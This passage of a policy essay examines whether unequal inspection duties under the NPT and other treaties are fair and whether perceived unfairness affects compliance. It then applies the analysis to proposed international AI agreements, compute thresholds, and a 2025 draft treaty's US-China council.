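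The saving also has to outweigh any harm the exemption does to the treaty. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye called himself an "institutional consequentialist", meaning that he counts long-term damage to rules and institutions among an act's consequences. If the exemption makes other governments less willing to strengthen inspections, that reluctance is part of the harm.

### Exchange

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald doesn't think fairness requires identical duties. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), she argues that states can tolerate an unequal rule as long as the inequality has a "principled basis". She finds that basis in the NPT's exchange of non-proliferation for disarmament.

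The five nuclear-weapon states have met part of their obligation to disarm. By Nye's count there were about 13,000 warheads in 2023, down from some 50,000 at the Cold War peak. Other estimates put the peak closer to 70,000. But Tannenwald points out that the United States was committing to an expensive modernisation of its arsenal even as it ratified modest cuts under New START. Britain and France signed a fifty-year pact to co-operate on maintaining their weapons.

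It is hard to say whether this breaks the bargain, because nobody specified exactly how much the nuclear states owed in return. Nye held that Article VI can't require prompt disarmament unless it would make the world more stable, and he thought conditions were not yet right. On that reading, the five could keep their weapons for a very long time without breaking the bargain. Tannenwald writes that the date for ending the inequality may be distant but "cannot be nonexistent". In her terms, the non-nuclear states accepted a "transformation regime", meant to lead to a disarmed world, and now see a "status quo regime" that manages the present division for the benefit of the nuclear powers.

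The exchange argument also creates a difficulty for the governments that rely on it. If states accept inspections in return for disarmament, a state that hasn't seen the disarmament has some excuse for refusing further inspections. Brazil reasons this way about the Additional Protocol. The excuse is weaker for the basic safeguards agreement, because each state also benefits from having its neighbours' plants inspected. For example, if Argentina stopped admitting inspectors in protest at American warheads, Brazil would be the first to suffer.

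States that gave up nuclear weapons were also promised access to nuclear technology in return. According to Tannenwald, suppliers' demands that customers forgo enrichment and reprocessing look unfair to these states, because they would have to give up something else while countries that already had such plants kept them.

### Relevant difference

A customs officer who searches one suitcase and waves another through is not necessarily unfair, if the first is more likely to contain contraband. Inspectors could likewise concentrate on the states that pose the most danger:

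*risk = chance of misuse × harm that misuse would do*

The second term is the problem for the NPT. If one country could do a hundred times as much damage as another, the weaker country would be the greater risk only if it were more than a hundred times as likely to misuse its capability. The United States and Russia have nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, so on this argument alone they would be inspected first.

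The five qualify for the exemption under the treaty because of the date of their first test, not their good behaviour. This weakens the argument defenders might make that the five are more responsible. Nye himself lists Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine among the things that have changed for the worse since the 1980s.

They might also say there is nothing to check, because the treaty lets the five have weapons. This is mostly true of ordinary safeguards, but the five also promised to negotiate on disarmament, and that promise can be checked. Tannenwald notes that the non-nuclear states have regularly proposed formal ways to monitor disarmament and that the nuclear powers firmly reject them.

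A better reply is that a country's first bomb can alarm its whole region, whereas a slightly larger American arsenal changes little. This justifies giving inspectors different tasks in the two kinds of state. In a non-nuclear state they would look for nuclear material being diverted to weapons, and in a nuclear state they could count warheads and check that the material is secure. The idea isn't fanciful, since American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads for years under New START.

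Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention already follow risk, since Russia and the United States received the most. The IAEA follows risk less strictly. According to Tannenwald, it spends money inspecting Canada and Germany, which are not the most likely proliferators, partly for the symbolic value of treating members alike. An inspectorate that followed only its estimates of risk would not inspect either country and would concentrate on governments it distrusted, and those governments would ask who had made the estimates.

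### Fair procedure

That question leads to a different account of fairness, which looks more at how people make and apply a rule than at who carries the burden. The best-known version in international law comes from the American lawyer Thomas Franck, who argued in 1990 that states feel a pull towards obeying a rule, even without enforcement, when they believe it was made and is applied through the right process. He proposed four tests, and the NPT's inspection rules meet some better than others.

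| Franck's test | What it asks | The NPT's inspection rules |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Is it clear what the rule requires? | Very clear for the inspected, down to kilograms and days, but vague on disarmament |
| Symbolic validation | Do ritual and history mark the rule as authoritative? | Fairly strong, with near-universal membership and regular review conferences, though the last three agreed no final document |
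| Coherence | Does it treat like cases alike, on a principle that also fits other rules? | Mixed, especially since suppliers exempted India |
| Adherence | Do accepted higher rules govern how states make and apply it? | Fairly strong, though the five also hold vetoes in the Security Council |

Franck noticed that clarity can conflict with good sense. A very simple rule, which he called an "idiot rule", is easy to apply but can give absurd results. A "sophist rule" has the exceptions and qualifications it needs, but anyone can twist it unless a trusted body interprets it. The NPT's 1967 cutoff date is a good example of an idiot rule, because nobody can dispute which side of it a country falls on or give a moral reason for the date. The IAEA's state-level planning is closer to a sophist rule. It allows for real differences between countries, so its fairness depends on whether governments trust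 the people making the judgments.

Treating similar states differently causes trouble even among allies. In 2013 South Korea wanted American permission to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, which the United States already allowed Japan to do. Tannenwald quotes Hahm Chaibong, the head of a research institute in Seoul, who called it "just unfair" to refuse his country on the suspicion that it might behave like North Korea. He objected only to the difference in treatment between South Korea and Japan, not to the privileges of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

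Other writers on procedure give more weight to whether states have a say in the rules and a right to appeal. They hold that a state can accept a result it dislikes if it helped make the rule, sees other states treated the same way and can contest a finding before someone other than its accuser. The IAEA does better on the first than on appeal, because its members elect most of the Board but can't take the Board's most serious finding to a tribunal.

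But good procedure can't remove every complaint. Even if inspectors treated a Japanese fuel plant with perfect courtesy, its American competitor would still have no inspectors. Tannenwald separates procedural justice, which covers the rules for inspection and enforcement, from distributive justice, which covers who gets security and technology. She faults the NPT on both. Franck also came to divide fairness into legitimate process and just distribution, and accepted that the two can conflict.

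As with legitimacy, believing that a rule is fair doesn't make it so. It is still sensible for diplomats to seek a treaty that the parties consider fair. Harald Müller, a German arms-control scholar, wrote in the Hiroshima Report (2013) that the treaty's balance is convincing only if the parties themselves feel that it is fair.

### When the strong carry more

Climate agreements also divide states into classes, but they put the heavier duties on the richer ones. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. The relevant differences used to justify this are that rich countries caused most of the early emissions and can better afford to make cuts.

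Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only industrialised countries had binding emissions targets, and they also faced the closest outside checks. Teams of experts reviewed their emissions accounts every year and sometimes visited. Developing countries reported less often and had no comparable review. These checks were far milder than nuclear inspections, since the experts mostly examined figures and questioned officials, but unlike nuclear inspections they fell more heavily on the generally more powerful countries.

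Powerful states did not accept this inequality for long. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set targets for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. The senators had a point, because the categories of rich and developing countries were still those set in 1992. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006 and still had no target. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, the Americans pressed for outside checks on China's emissions cuts. China resisted, and the two settled on "international consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty.

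The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced the fixed lists with one system of reporting and expert review for everyone. Developing countries that need flexibility can, for example, have experts review their reports remotely instead of visiting. Each country decides whether it needs this, and the reviewers may not question the decision. This avoids the insult of an imposed category but lets a capable country claim easier terms. Even so, the United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Putting more of the burden on the strongest states may be fairer, but it gives them a reason to leave, and few other states can penalize them for leaving.

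The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals was clearer about how long unequal treatment would last. It gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to meet the controls, so both they and the other countries knew when the difference would end. It later added a fund to help the developing countries.

### Conditions for a fair unequal regime

| View | An unequal inspection duty is fair if | An arrangement that would fail |
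|---|---|---|
| Consent | The state accepted it without threats, understood how long it would last and can leave | Germany's disarmament terms in 1919 |
| Consequences | It makes people safer, including those in the inspected states, than any equal rule that governments could realistically agree on | An exemption that saves little money and discourages others from accepting inspectors |
| Exchange | The other side delivers what it promised, and the inspected state can tell whether it has | Inspection in return for disarmament with no deadline or monitoring |
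| Relevant difference | Inspection follows danger, and a state's position changes when its activities do | Classes based permanently on a 1967 date |
| Fair procedure | The rule is clear, treats like cases alike and gives inspected states a voice and an appeal | Findings that only the accusers can review |

These views can lead to different judgments of the same inspection. The inspections of Iraq after 1991 were unfair if fairness requires consent, but someone who cares mainly about consequences could still defend them because they destroyed weapons of the kind Iraq had used against Iran and its own Kurdish population. If fairness depends on procedure, South Korea's complaint has force even if American caution made the region safer.

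Most standards of fairness can justify requiring Japan to admit inspectors, since Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty freely, can take part in the IAEA's decisions and is safer when its neighbours admit inspectors too. The exemption for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states is much harder to defend. Inspecting an American fuel plant has little value, which is a good reason for the IAEA to go there less often, but it doesn't justify letting the American government decide whether inspectors may come at all.

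## Does perceived unfairness make states refuse or break inspection rules?

An exemption can be hard to defend and still do little harm. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons admits inspectors under the NPT, although the American government decides whether they may enter its own plants. Governments that think this unfair could act on the belief in four ways:

- They could stay out of the agreement, as India has stayed out of the NPT.
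- They could keep their existing duties but refuse new ones, as Brazil and Egypt do with the Additional Protocol.
- They could co-operate grudgingly, by delaying inspectors, arguing over access or hiding things, as Germany did in the 1920s.
- They could withdraw, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003.

Declining the protocol breaks no rule, but a state that leaves the NPT alarms its neighbours and loses most nuclear trade. According to NTI, an American research group, some governments already called the protocol voluntary while the IAEA's Board was negotiating it in 1996–97, and both of the agency's directors general in that period agreed. A mild grievance might lead a government to decline the protocol, but it would take a much stronger one to make it leave the treaty.

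### Why states keep agreements

Researchers usually explain compliance by interest, capacity or legitimacy. Suppose a state has failed to declare a small nuclear plant.

| Explanation | Why the state didn't declare the plant | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | It expected to gain by hiding the plant | Larger penalties or rewards, and better detection |
| Capacity | It misread the rule or had too few trained staff | Clearer rules and technical help |
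| Legitimacy | It didn't think the rule deserved obedience | Fairer terms or a fairer procedure |

If interest is what matters, a government weighs the possible gain from cheating against what it could lose:

*a state complies if benefits of the agreement + (chance of detection × penalty) > gain from cheating*

This calculation leaves out resentment, but unequal inspection can still change the result. If a state's rival is exempt from inspection, the agreement protects that state less and so benefits it less. India had this kind of reason to refuse a treaty that let China keep its nuclear weapons, and would have had it even if its government cared nothing about fairness. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of resentment of unequal rules from the effect of lost security.

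Abram and Antonia Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, developed the capacity explanation in the 1990s. They thought that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time it takes to put new rules into effect. They therefore preferred technical help and discussion to sanctions. Their explanation fits the slow updating of Small Quantities Protocols well, but it doesn't fit Iraq's concealment of its biological weapons programme.

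The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance may only mean that treaties require what states would have done anyway. A country with no reactors, for example, can easily comply with the NPT. They argued that agreements requiring more of states need stronger enforcement.

Franck's theory of fair process is one version of the legitimacy explanation. Unlike the other two explanations, this one predicts that a government that accepts a rule as proper will obey it even when cheating would be safe and useful, and that a government that thinks a rule improper will resist it even when resisting harms its interests. To test this, researchers need cases in which fairness and self-interest would lead a government to act differently, and those are rare.

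### Disarmament and support for non-proliferation

The main academic debate about the NPT's unfairness is more about disarmament than inspection. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, examined the "linkage hypothesis", the idea that other states support non-proliferation more when the nuclear powers seem committed to disarming. He compared the arguments on each side but did not test the hypothesis statistically.

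His summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), separates direct links from indirect ones. A link is direct when a nuclear power's weapons or policies drive another state to seek a bomb. It is indirect when states that feel cheated stop helping to enforce the rules, which makes it easier for someone else to get a bomb.

Knopf thinks fairness is the strongest reason to expect a connection between whether the nuclear powers keep their side of the bargain and whether other states co-operate. The nuclear powers ask others to accept new duties, such as the Additional Protocol, before meeting their own obligations, and psychological research has found that people react strongly to unequal treatment. Some governments might then withhold co-operation even though they don't want anyone else to get nuclear weapons. He expects the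 effect to be modest because many other things influence these decisions.

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested a related claim with data on the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011. He found no relationship between the size of the arsenal and whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states gave sensitive nuclear assistance to non-nuclear states, or how states voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. The results held when he measured the arsenal in other ways.

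This is good evidence against a simple direct link, but none of these outcomes measures whether a state accepts inspections. Security Council votes also leave out most of the states with a grievance, since only 15 governments sit on the Council and five of them are the nuclear powers. The size of the American arsenal can't explain why South Africa accepted the protocol and Brazil refused, because in any given year it is the same for every country.

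Knopf and Kroenig could both be right. Knopf says that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the nuclear powers mean to keep them indefinitely. That makes his claim harder to disprove, because a government can always say that the latest cut wasn't the kind it wanted. But he does think one specific step, American ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, would be an especially strong signal. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and has not approved it since, so nobody knows how other states would respond.

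Sceptics doubt that other governments respond to American disarmament at all. New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*, on the website of the former American official Christopher Ford, argues that American disarmament policy may have improved the atmosphere at NPT meetings but did not change what governments said or did. Reif (2013) cites a more divided judgment from a bipartisan commission that reported to Congress in 2009. The commission doubted that American cuts would influence North Korea or Iran, but warned that other countries might not support non-proliferation efforts if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps. Its members were experienced, but they were forecasting this effect and had not measured it.

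### Fairness in negotiations

Cecilia Albin of Uppsala University and Daniel Druckman, a negotiation specialist, studied just over 60 international negotiations on trade, the environment and arms control. They checked whether the procedure was fair, for instance whether everyone affected had a seat and a real chance to influence the result. They also checked whether the parties used principles of fair distribution, such as equality or need, in bargaining. They then compared both with how effective the talks were, including how much the parties agreed on and how long it took.

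Albin's summary in PINPoints (2013), a magazine on negotiation, gives these results for about twenty arms control cases:

| | Talks between two parties | Talks among many parties |
|---|---|---|
| Fairer procedure | More effective talks | Fewer issues settled |
| More use of fair-distribution principles | Deals that split gains instead of creating joint ones | More substantial agreements |

Albin and Druckman's *Bargaining over Weapons* reports that the strong effect of fair procedure in bilateral talks came largely from five of the ten cases. Albin found the multilateral result hard to explain, but she suggests that states which want the talks to fail may benefit from taking part, and that very large negotiations can become overloaded. If she is right, giving every state a say in an inspection treaty could make it fairer but less substantial.

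The project measured whether negotiators reached agreements, not whether governments later obeyed them. *Equality Matters* (Albin and Druckman, 2012) came closer to measuring compliance by studying how long peace agreements lasted in civil wars. It found that they lasted longer when the terms treated the parties equally, and that other principles of distribution had no such effect. The sample was sixteen wars from 1990 to 1995, according to Druckman's *Justice Turning Points and Bridging Research and Practice*. Former enemies who must share a country face very different choices from a government that dislikes the NPT, so this is only weak evidence that equal terms would make inspection agreements last.

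Experiments can separate fairness from interest more clearly, because the researcher decides what each side stands to gain. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a prize, and if the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept a dollar. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), ran the game for a $100 lottery prize with 102 American policy and business elites, who had an average of 21 years of experience, and 132 college students. On average, the elites would accept no less than $31 and the students no less than $25. The most experienced elites tended to demand more.

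Experience in diplomacy and business therefore doesn't seem to stop people from rejecting low offers. But a player who settles for $31 out of $100 still accepts a very unequal bargain. Players may also reject offers out of spite or a habit of bargaining hard. And a government that turns down inspections risks much more than a lottery prize.

Survey experiments have mostly tested public opinion on climate agreements, with mixed results. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve reported in 2013 that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred agreements that more countries joined and that divided the costs by a recognised principle of fairness. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz reported in 2014 that people in the United States and 25 other countries had little enthusiasm for making their own country's efforts depend on what other countries did. Neither result transfers easily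 to inspections, which can expose military secrets and which the public seldom hears about.

### What treaty texts can show

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament maintain a database of 128 arms control agreements. The centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists separate datasets on the agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, and the ways of verifying compliance. Its *AMC Data* describes a two-day online research sprint in April 2026 in which more than 20 teams used the data.

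A team at a separate 48-hour hackathon on AI safety scored the same 128 agreements on access (the authority to inspect), burden (the work of reporting and complying) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Bilateral agreements had more inspection and heavier duties, while multilateral ones had more consultation but weaker powers to inspect.

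Access and burden are linked partly by definition, since an inspector's right to enter a plant is also the owner's duty to open it. The lag in recourse is more informative, and it matches the IAEA's model agreement, under which a state can't challenge the Board's most serious finding before the tribunal. But the scores don't show which states carry the burden. The NPT looks mild on this measure, probably because its text leaves the details of inspection to separate agreements that only some of its parties have to sign.

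Mutual inspection is the norm in treaties between two states, but it is also common in larger ones. In *Who Watches*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. They found that the parties inspected each other in 53 percent of the multilateral cases, a body created by the treaty did so in 26 percent, and an outside body did so in 21 percent. International bodies handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violator, but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. States may want a neutral inspector when one of them accuses another, but 13 is a small number. An unused right, such as the challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention, also counts as much as a weekly visit in these figures.

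*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification is. Three American-Russian treaties scored highest: START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, with 59, New START with 57 and the INF Treaty with 54. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal followed with 49. The paper attributes the American-Russian scores to "political symmetry", because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand checks of each other. Symmetry can't explain the Iranian deal, in which only Iran accepted the extra inspections, so strict verification can apparently also come from pressure.

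Some of the scores are also odd. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties inspect any station on the continent at any time, yet it scored 17, slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than any other study to asking whether inspections put states off. It looked at how many signatories of each agreement had failed to ratify it, and found no statistically significant link with the number of verification mechanisms, with procedures for compliance and disputes, or with whether the agreement was bilateral. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly fewer missing ratifications. But the count only includes states that signed, so it misses refusals like India's. The number of mechanisms also doesn't show whether they apply to every party.

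States often avoid inspections even when nobody asks for unequal ones. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 percent of the 128 agreements had no oversight. Their top category of oversight is less reliable, because they define it by an independent body with access rights but include the INF Treaty, whose parties sent their own inspectors.

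Two days is very little time to design and check a measure. Better scoring would fix some of these problems, but it wouldn't show what governments thought of the rules, because a treaty's text doesn't record that.

### Why protest is a poor guide

Acceptance figures for the Additional Protocol at least show what governments did. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 73 percent of the states without nuclear weapons had brought one into force by the end of 2024.

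The five powers were exempt from full inspection whether or not other states accepted the protocol, so the exemption alone can't explain why some states accepted it and others didn't. Those states must differ in some other way, such as how much they mind the exemption, what they want to hide or how badly they need foreign suppliers.

The reasons governments give for refusing inspection rules can be misleading. Suppose 100 governments all think the exemption is unfair. The 20 with sensitive technology to protect refuse the protocol and cite unfairness, while the other 80, which have no such technology, accept it. Someone who read only the refusers' statements could conclude that perceived unfairness caused every refusal, even if all 20 would also have refused under equal rules.

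Silence is also misleading, because the other eighty governments resent the rule but still obey it. VCDNP (2018) surveyed 20 states and Euratom about their experience of the protocol, but all of them already had one. The survey can help show how much work the protocol takes, but not what kept other states away.

A better comparison would match states with similar nuclear industries, alliances and secrets but different opinions of the NPT, though few such pairs exist. South Africa and Brazil are fairly similar in industry and history, but both consider the treaty unfair, and they still made different choices about inspection rules.

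### Which effects have good support

The evidence that perceived unfairness matters is strongest for states refusing new inspection duties. Brazil linked its obligations to disarmament years before it made refusing the protocol official policy, as Knopf's argument would predict. Because the protocol is voluntary, an aggrieved government can also easily act on its complaint by refusing it. Perceived unfairness probably makes refusal more likely among states that have another reason to refuse, and gives them an argument that others find hard to dismiss. There is little sign that perceived unfairness is enough by itself, because many states with the same complaint accepted the protocol.

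The evidence that perceived unfairness makes states stay out of treaties is weaker. India is the leading case, but it also wanted a nuclear option against China. Egypt has stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention in protest at Israel, not at the convention's rules, which are the same for every state.

States often co-operate grudgingly with imposed inspections, but Germany and Iraq both had weapons to hide, which alone would explain most of their obstruction. Iran's decision to bar experienced inspectors in 2023 is harder to interpret, because it cited political abuse by Western states while its dispute with the IAEA over undeclared uranium was still open. None of the quantitative studies measures how willingly states co-operate once inspectors arrive, so it is plausible but unproven that perceived unfairness makes them co-operate less.

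Almost no ordinary inspected states support withdrawal. When North Korea first gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, it accused the IAEA of partiality. But the agency had recently found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, and was asking to inspect two more sites. No state has left over the five powers' exemption, even after the 1995 extension made that exemption permanent. For most governments, the consequences of leaving would be far worse than the burden of inspections. Powerful states can leave agreements with less harm to themselves, as the United States did when it quit the Paris climate agreement.

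## Whom would proposed AI agreements inspect?

Proposed AI treaties exist only as drafts and research papers, so no government has yet had to decide whether to accept inspections under one. The proposals set out each state's obligations, but they aren't evidence of how states would behave. Most base those obligations on an amount of computation rather than a list of countries.

### Why the proposals count computation

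Training an AI model adjusts its internal numbers through an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of this arithmetic, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies.

Governments would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that discovering them after training is too late if the model can cause serious harm or thieves can steal it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of. Compute is easier to control, because a developer can estimate it before a run starts and the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips that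 inspectors can count. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, since a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less of it.

A compute threshold is formally activity-based. The duty applies only to laboratories that train above the threshold, and it is the same in Texas as in São Paulo. But the number chosen largely determines which countries inspectors visit. Belfield's regime would start at about 10²⁶ FLOP and concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, most of them in the United States and China. A threshold of 10²² FLOP, ten thousand times lower, could reach universities and small companies in many more countries.

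### The draft of November 2025

The most detailed text uses the lower number. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group known for arguing that superintelligence, AI much better than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. Their treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. They admit that the political will for this doesn't exist and that their numbers are guesses. The limits on training are:

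- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval first and accepts monitoring during the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.

The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters.

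The two kinds of limit fit together. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) at a common level of precision, and a real training run might achieve half of that:

*speed of 16 chips = 16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second*

*time to 10²² FLOP ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days*

*time to 10²⁴ FLOP ≈ 126 million seconds, or about four years*

The largest cluster that could go unmonitored would therefore take about two weeks to reach the approval threshold and years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume the chips use lower-precision numbers, which makes them run twice as fast.

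These limits would also apply to the United States and China, and would probably restrict them the most. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed ceiling. Each country's inspectors would work in the other's data centres. The NPT imposes nothing comparable on the five nuclear-weapon states.

### The same training run in Brazil and the United States

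Suppose a company in São Paulo and another in Texas each want to train a model with 3×10²² FLOP, which would take about 17 hours on 1,000 H100s. Both would first have to go through the same procedure, run by an international staff called the Coalition Technical Body.

| Step | Run in Brazil | Run in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The government reports the run, with all the code and data | Brazil reports | The United States reports |
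| The technical body reviews the code and data | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors at the site approve the run in writing | One American and one Chinese, both foreign | One American and one Chinese, only one of them foreign |
| The technical body can order a pause if the model looks dangerous | Brazil can't veto the order | The United States can veto the order |
| The technical body passes on what it learns | To Washington and Beijing | To Washington and Beijing |

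The Texan and Brazilian companies have the same duties until their runs need approval. Inspectors representing the United States and China must approve every monitored run, wherever it takes place, and inspectors from either country can refuse or demand changes. The Texan company therefore needs one foreign government to agree and the Brazilian company needs two, while Brazil has no say over either run.

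The United States might readily approve an American training run, but China could still block it. Washington could then block Chinese runs in return, much as Washington and Moscow could each retaliate over missile inspections. Brazil would have no such leverage. The approval rule is therefore reciprocal between the two frontier powers and based on status for everyone else.

Brazil's company would also risk its commercial secrets. Inspectors may not take data away from the site, and the technical body must guard against copying. But under another article, the technical body may not withhold any information from the American and Chinese governments, whose countries are home to the company's strongest competitors. West German nuclear firms had a similar fear in the 1960s, although their inspectors would come from an international agency.

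### A council of two

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would set policy and appoint the head of the technical body. The Council would act only when both agree, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

This matters most for challenge inspections. Any party could request one, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of an elected council votes to stop it. Their draft instead requires both the United States and China to approve each inspection, so each could block any inspection of its own territory, while a country such as Brazil could not.

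Both would also have to agree before the Council could find that a party had broken the treaty. Any party with credible evidence that a project was aimed at superintelligence could use force against it as a last resort. The Council would review the attack afterwards, so the United States could veto a finding that an American strike was unjustified.

The two governments could even amend the treaty by themselves. Other parties could recommend changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", yet their article on amendments requires only the Council's agreement. They also compare the Council with the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the IAEA's wider membership elects most of that Board, so the Council is closer to a UN Security Council with only two members, both permanent.

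Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers in other countries who had worked on restricted topics, and would place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The researchers' own governments could only watch the interviews for misconduct.

Scher and colleagues justify this structure by the distribution of power. They argue that no agreement could work without both countries, that each will want to verify the other for itself, and that a council of two can act quickly. The Council could later admit more members or invite other governments to its discussions, and only its members would pay for the regular budget. These are good reasons to give both countries a seat, but weaker reasons to require both to approve a modest training run in São Paulo, which the technical body could review on its own.

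### Proposals modelled on older treaties

Other proposals would assign inspections to an international agency or tie them to the supply of chips. The table compares two of Belfield's proposals with the part of the 2025 draft that comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Proposal and model | Whom it would inspect | Who would inspect | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's International AI Agency, after the IAEA | Owners of the largest clusters in member states | The agency's auditors | Member governments, probably the United States and its allies |
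| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, after the NPT | States that want to import the most advanced chips | The same agency | The states that control the chip supply |
| Scher and colleagues' challenge inspections, after the Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party under suspicion | A team acceptable to both the accuser and the accused | The United States and China |

Belfield's proposed agency would first compare what companies publish with what they promised, then try remote monitoring, and visit data centres last. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. American companies would be among the main subjects, so on this point the plan is fairer than the NPT. But Belfield expects China to remain outside because of American distrust and its own objections to export controls. Membership would then depend partly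 on a country's alliances, even though the inspection threshold would not.

Members of Belfield's chip agreement would enforce the agency's standards by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He calculates that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively. He concedes that critics could accuse the agreement of creating an "unfair divide" like the NPT's, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it. He responds that export controls already deny chips to some countries, whereas his agreement would give them a way to qualify. That is a fair point, but the suppliers would still decide what others must do to qualify.

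In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) explain that proposals keep imitating the NPT because it is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technologies with a strong historical precedent. They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of such a technology without having a substitute for it. They also note that the IAEA monitors mainly regional powers and that great powers have not accepted similarly invasive monitoring.

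That last claim is too strong, given the American and Soviet inspections under the INF Treaty. But the two governments were admitting each other's inspectors, which supports Scher and colleagues' decision to make verification between Washington and Beijing reciprocal. The treaty doesn't show that either would admit inspectors answering to Brazil or to an elected council.

Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss another option, an international monopoly in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. This would need less invasive monitoring than inspecting every country's projects, but might reduce national sovereignty. Belfield also proposes that an American-led partnership of governments and companies carry out the largest training runs. If the partnership absorbed the other projects, inspections elsewhere would protect its lead as well as public safety.

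Better technology could reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose special hardware in data centres and a jointly checked facility that could verify computations without revealing their contents. They think states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Such a facility would help the Brazilian company keep its secrets, though Brazil's government would still want a say in how it worked.

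### How a neutral threshold can favour those already ahead

The 2025 draft bans new training above 10²⁴ FLOP but allows continued use of existing models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models exceeded that limit. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. Owners could also train their existing models further with up to 10²³ FLOP, but would need approval above 10²² FLOP. A Brazilian company starting after the treaty could not build an equivalent of GPT-4 with the same training methods.

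A country without its own large AI models could still download published ones. Scher and colleagues allow their continued use partly because nobody could recall the copies. That reason doesn't apply to models that companies keep on their own servers, but the draft agreement also aims to preserve the benefits of existing AI. What a country had done by a certain date would affect what it could have afterwards, as with the NPT's 1967 cutoff.

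Exceptions could widen the gap. The technical body could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but the United States or China could veto any exception. Countries without a chip industry would also have trouble building one, because every transfer of equipment for making AI chips would need the Council's agreement. The draft's worldwide ban on research into better AI chips would hurt the leading companies too, but it would make them harder to overtake.

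Improving algorithms create a further problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. To keep restricting the same abilities, regulators would have to lower the threshold at that rate:

*threshold after n years = original threshold ÷ 3ⁿ*

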